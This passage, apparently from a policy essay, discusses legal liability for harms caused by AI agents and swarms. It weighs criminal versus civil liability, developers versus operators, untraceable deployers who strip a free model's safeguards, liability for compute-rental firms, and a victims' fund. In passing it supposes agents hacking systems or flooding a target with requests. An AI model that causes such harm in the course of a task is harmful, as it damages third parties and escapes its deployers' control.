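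This is better than convicting every owner whose agent hacks something. Slabe objects that punishing a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express and discourage valuable research. Careful companies would also have less reason to report an incident if doing so led straight to a conviction.

Slabe's version also has a gap, because the offence would apply only to businesses that develop a model, not to those that use somebody else's, however recklessly. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make both developers and operators liable for hacking, in criminal and civil cases (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). For competing swarms, including operators is important because they set the tasks and permissions.

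Criminal law can help deter harms that a company lacks the assets to pay for, because an executive may fear prison more than the company's bankruptcy. Slabe worked on Australian workplace laws under which officers face up to 25 years in prison if their negligence causes a death. But criminal law would be the wrong tool for the mapping failure, because sending 30 extra requests a second wouldn't be a crime if a person did it, and using an agent shouldn't make it one.

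Neither Steinberg's proposal nor Weil's works against a deployer nobody can identify. Under Weil's rule, victims could still claim from the developer, which is usually easy to find. But they might get nothing if someone had downloaded a free model and removed its safeguards. The developer would argue that the model was no longer the same product, and the EU's new directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply non-commercially.

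Intermediaries can help close part of this gap. Under the same directive, a distributor that can't name the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of a request can become liable itself. Governments could apply this rule to companies that rent out computing power. A company that rented a thousand chips to an anonymous customer would have to name the customer or pay for the damage, so it would soon start checking who its customers were.

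Some deployers will stay hidden anyway. In Britain, people injured by untraceable drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund from drivers' premiums. Developers and cloud companies could pay into a similar fund for victims of untraceable agents. The fund would not deter the person who ran the swarm, so it should have the right to recover its money from them if the police find them.
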